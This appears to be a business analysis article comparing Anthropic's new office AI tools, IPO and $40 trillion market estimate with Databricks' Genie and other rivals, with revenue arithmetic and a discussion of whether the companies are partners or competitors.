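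Anthropic has its own reasons to look for more customers. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, more than in the first half combined, according to the research firm Sacra. But five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, nearly 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace.

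### What Anthropic launched

At the San Francisco launch of Anthropic's new office tools, its chief product officer, Ami Vora, said that engineers could now delegate entire tasks to AI. Most other teams worked much as before, apart from faster emails and meeting summaries. *Anthropic launches new suits of AI office productivity tools* (Forlini, 2026) describes five products meant to change that.

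| Product | What it does | Availability at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Meetings | Joins a video call, answers questions in the call's chat and starts on the resulting work | Beta for Team and Enterprise plans, on Google Meet only |
| Claude Whiteboards | Turns a spoken discussion into a board with a timeline, owners and dates | Beta |
| Claude Sheets | Lets a team build and edit a spreadsheet together with Claude, then export it | Beta |
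| Claude Data, formerly Claude Dashboards | Connects Claude to the systems that hold a company's most important figures | Paid plans |
| Claude Connectors | Let Claude read from other applications and act in them | More than 9,000 applications |

Meetings, Whiteboards and Sheets are for groups. Groups are a sensible target, because in Microsoft's Copilot trial an assistant for individuals made no significant difference to time spent in meetings. If the bakery's sales manager took the supermarket buyer's call on Google Meet, she could add Claude as a participant. It could look up last year's orders and draft a plan while they talked, and she would find the results in her Claude account afterwards. The buyer would see Claude on the call and might be less frank about why he was ordering less.

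The office worker would still have to bring Claude into the call, while the always-on Genie is supposed to find the problem by itself. Anthropic and Databricks are therefore automating different parts of her day.

Claude Data competes with Genie most directly. It connects to a data warehouse, where a company gathers its records for analysis, or to the system salespeople use to track their customers. The manager could ask it how much the supermarket ordered last month, which is the kind of question Genie was built to answer.

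Microsoft's shares fell more than 2% after the announcement. Investors may have seen a threat to Excel, but share prices had been volatile for weeks, so the fall is weak evidence of that. Forlini also said customers might pay for AI-generated material that nobody uses.

### What the $40 trillion measures

Anthropic estimates that knowledge workers' work was worth more than $40 trillion worldwide in 2025. The estimate appears in the prospectus for its share offering, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), in a passage that Oreskovic quotes. The company describes its near-term opportunity as making these workers more productive "to expand this value".

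The $40 trillion is the value of the work people do, most of which employers pay for as wages. It isn't spending on AI. The world economy produces about $120 trillion a year, and the International Labour Organization estimates that slightly more than half of world income goes to workers. If the $40 trillion were all pay, knowledge workers would receive almost two-thirds of everything the world's workers earn, so Anthropic has probably either counted more than pay or defined knowledge work broadly.

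In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to give investors a "total addressable market" of more than $30 trillion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, defines the term as the annual revenue a company would have if it captured its whole market. Uber, the taxi app, claimed $6 trillion in 2019 by counting the miles people travel in private cars and on public transport. Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called Anthropic's figure absurd because the whole American economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. Comparing the figure with the American economy alone is a little unfair, since Anthropic sells worldwide, but Hickey is right that no company could collect that much.

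A rough formula shows how much lies between the value of the work and a company's revenue:

revenue = W × g × s × m

W is the value of the work, g is the share by which AI raises it, s is the part of that gain that customers pay to AI sellers, and m is one company's share of those payments. Suppose AI makes knowledge workers 5% more productive, customers hand over 20% of the gain, and Anthropic gets 30% of that. Its revenue from office work would be

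$40 trillion × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30 = $120 billion

Halving each of the three percentages would reduce the answer to $15 billion. Nobody knows any of them well, so the $40 trillion figure is little help in predicting future sales.

What a company pays for an AI assistant can be small compared with what it spends on its employees. The company in the pricing example has 1,000 employees. If each costs $60 an hour and works 160 hours a month, their work costs $9.6 million a month. A Genie bill of $5,000 is about 0.05% of that.

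Alex Brunicki of the investment firm Backed VC told Nolan that the market for AI that does a job from start to finish is the labour market for that job. But a seller could rarely charge as much as the worker earned, because a rival would offer the same work for less. The Fortune opinion article estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are pushing down the price of using AI by 30% to 50% a year. If the price fell by 40% a year, a task that costs $10 today would cost about $2 in three years.

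In June, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, the data firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that the company would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify that valuation. That is only about 1% of $40 trillion, but five to seven times Anthropic's revenue pace in the third quarter. It is also well above the close to $200 billion a year that Nolan reports Anthropic is aiming for by the end of the decade.

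### How the share offering went

Anthropic had expected to sell 825 million shares in its IPO at $70 to $78 each, but it sold 980 million at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

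Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That was about 13% below the opening price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows.

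Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, did not want to buy. He told Krudy that Anthropic's valuation was "too rich for our tastes", and mentioned doubts about the size of its market and how well it could defend its position.

The share price shows that investors expect Anthropic to grow a great deal, but not where they expect the growth to come from. They may be counting on accountants and sales managers, or on programmers who use more AI every month. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan built mainly around AI that helps develop better AI. On that reading, office products earn money in the meantime.

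### What Databricks earns from AI

Databricks is much smaller than Anthropic and still private. In August, Databricks (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion at a valuation of $190 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Coatue. It reported a revenue run rate above $7 billion, up more than 80% in a year. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a fast-growing company's run rate is higher than its revenue over the past 12 months.

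Databricks' investors paid about 27 times that run rate. Anthropic's offer price was about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Snowflake was worth about 15 times its annualised revenue in June, based on figures in *千亿美元估值AI独角兽营收创新高！ARR暴涨80%，AI产品年入115亿* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Databricks therefore has to keep growing quickly to be worth what its investors paid, and it can't do that by selling only to data specialists.

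AI products already bring in about a quarter of Databricks' revenue. The figures below come from the company's February results (Databricks, 2026) and Ghodsi's June announcement.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue run rate | $5.4 billion | $6.9 billion | 28% |
| Run rate of AI products | $1.4 billion | $1.7 billion | 21% |
| AI products' share | 26% | 25% | |

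Tunguz, an investor who blogs about software companies, wrote in June that Databricks' AI products were growing faster than the company as a whole, and that their run rate had been $1 billion six months earlier. But between February and June, the AI products seem to have grown slightly more slowly than the rest, though the figures are rounded, so the difference may not be real. Most of Databricks' growth in those months came from its other products, some of which may have grown because AI agents were using them.

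In August Databricks gave separate revenue run rates for its data warehouse ($1.5 billion) and for Lakebase, a database built for agents ($100 million), but not for Genie. Genie One can't be bringing in much directly during its free period.

Ghodsi told CNBC in June that agents were driving up both usage and Databricks' computing costs, according to *Databricks sales growth tops 80%, but margin are shrinking* (2026). He expected a fall in the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. An assistant that works all day could reduce the margin further unless customers pay for the extra work.

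### Routes into the office

Every seller starts from something it already has and must acquire the rest.

| Starting point | Sellers | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company data | Databricks, Snowflake | Access to the official figures and the permissions on them | Most office workers don't spend their day there |
| Office software | Microsoft, Google | Email, documents and meetings are already in their products | Many of the figures are in other companies' systems |
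| AI models | Anthropic, OpenAI | Early use of their own best models | They must connect to everything else |
| Personal agents | OpenAI, Meta | People can sign up without their employer | Employers may not let them connect work accounts |

The difference would show at the bakery on the day the supermarket cut its order. The bakery probably uses Microsoft or Google for email, so that company's assistant could find the supermarket buyer's message. Genie could find the drop in the orders table even if the buyer never wrote. Claude could hear the buyer explain the cut if somebody had invited it to the call. These differences are shrinking because connectors now let each assistant reach at least some of the others' material.

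Horowitz and McGuiness, who invest in Databricks, argue that the data is the best place to start. In their view, people's daily work depends to a surprising extent on their employer's record-keeping system, which is limited by its database. A bakery that updates its order records once a week can't respond to a cancellation the same day, however good its assistant is. But the bakery could fix this with a better database and still give its staff another company's assistant.

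Databricks' staff cite their own use of Genie as evidence. Ron Gabrisko, the company's chief revenue officer, uses it to predict revenue and puts the error at 1% to 2%, according to 许's account of a podcast interview, *10年，1百万美元到70亿美元ARR！“当红炸子鸡”Databrick讲述“企业级AI的核心护城河”*. He also uses it to prepare for meetings and find customers who are likely to leave. Revenue from a thousand large customers may be fairly predictable even without Genie, so it would be more useful to know how far off the company's forecasts were before they used it.

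Snowflake's approach is almost the same as Databricks'. In November 2025 it released Snowflake Intelligence, which lets employees ask questions about company data in ordinary language. A company that already keeps its records with either provider has little reason to move them just to get the other's assistant.

Microsoft and Google make the software that office workers are most used to. When Microsoft added its Teams chat and meeting software to Office at no extra charge, many companies stopped looking for an alternative. Slack, a rival, complained to the European Commission in 2020, and in 2025 Microsoft committed to selling Office more cheaply without Teams. An assistant that comes with a company's email could win in the same way, even if it isn't the best. But Microsoft has so far charged extra for its assistant, Copilot, which gives competitors more of a chance.

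OpenAI sells ChatGPT to companies and also sells to workers as individuals. Its personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative, using accounts their owner has connected. In December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Meta has a similar agent, Muse, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. Neither agent has an obvious way to read the bakery's order table. But an employee who gets used to an agent booking her travel and answering her personal email may want the same one at work, much as people brought their iPhones to the office before employers approved them.

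### Partners or rivals?

Databricks depends on companies it also competes with. It signed a five-year agreement with Anthropic in March 2025 and made a similar deal with OpenAI that September. Genie One runs on models from both, and customers can use Claude on Databricks' platform to build their own agents. Microsoft sells Databricks on its cloud alongside a competing data platform, Fabric.

Suppose, using invented prices, that one of the sales manager's questions takes 10 cents' worth of model use and 5 cents' worth of database computing. If she asks Genie, Databricks charges for both and pays Anthropic for the model. If she asks Claude Data, and the bakery's records are in Databricks, Anthropic charges for the model and Databricks still charges 5 cents for the computing. Both companies earn something whichever assistant she uses, so they have good reason to stay on good terms.

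Databricks and Anthropic can also each try to shrink the other's share. If Databricks answered the question with an open-weight model that cost it 2 cents, Anthropic would get nothing. Databricks openly sells this ability, and its August announcement promoted "smart routing" and switching to cheaper models. Anthropic could make Claude Data so convenient that nobody at the bakery opened Genie.

Ghodsi expects AI companies to specialise, which would leave room for both. Gabrisko argues that models are becoming interchangeable, while a company's data, permissions and definitions stay with it for years. A customer can replace Claude with another model in an afternoon but might need years to move its records. He lists context, control, choice and cost as customers' main concerns, and Databricks sells something for each.

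The argument is strong on data but weaker on models. Claude Fable 5.2 did clearly better than GPT-6.2 Astra in Epoch AI's November tests, so the leading models aren't interchangeable yet. If they become interchangeable, Anthropic will have even more reason to compete with Databricks, because its main product will be a commodity and it will need something else to sell. Anthropic also doesn't need to move anyone's records, since it can work with permission to read them.

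Claude could even use Genie's advantage, because outside agents can consult Genie Ontology. The bakery could pay Databricks for the ontology while its staff talked only to Claude. Databricks would then have a steady business that few office workers had heard of. That would be a decent result for most suppliers, but it may fall short of what investors expect from Databricks, which they value at 27 times its revenue.

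Companies can be partners and rivals for a long time. Netflix has run on Amazon's cloud for years while competing with Amazon's video service. Amazon can't easily take over Netflix's viewers by hosting its films, but Anthropic has a more central role in Genie because it supplies the part that interprets the question and writes the answer.

To help settle the matter, someone could run the same Claude model on the same company data, once through Genie with its ontology and once through Claude Data, and compare the answers. A large lead for Genie would support specialisation, because it would mean that Databricks adds something Anthropic can't easily copy. Without the ontology, Genie Code led only narrowly in Databricks' 401-task test. If the lead stayed that small with the ontology on, customers would have little reason to pay for a separate assistant.

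Usage records would be just as informative, because a company that pays for both assistants can count how many of its database queries start in each. If the sales staff gradually moved from Genie to Claude while total queries kept rising, Databricks would be keeping its data business but losing office workers as users of its assistant. The free period for Genie One ends in February. Customers will then have to decide whether it is worth paying for, and Databricks could publish its revenue from the product.

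The earliest sign of rivalry may come from how Anthropic and Databricks treat each other. Anthropic could keep its newest models for its own products for a few months before offering them to Databricks, or Databricks could make an open-weight model Genie's default. If they instead renew their agreement when it runs out in 2030, and Genie and Claude Data are both still on sale, Ghodsi will have been mostly right.
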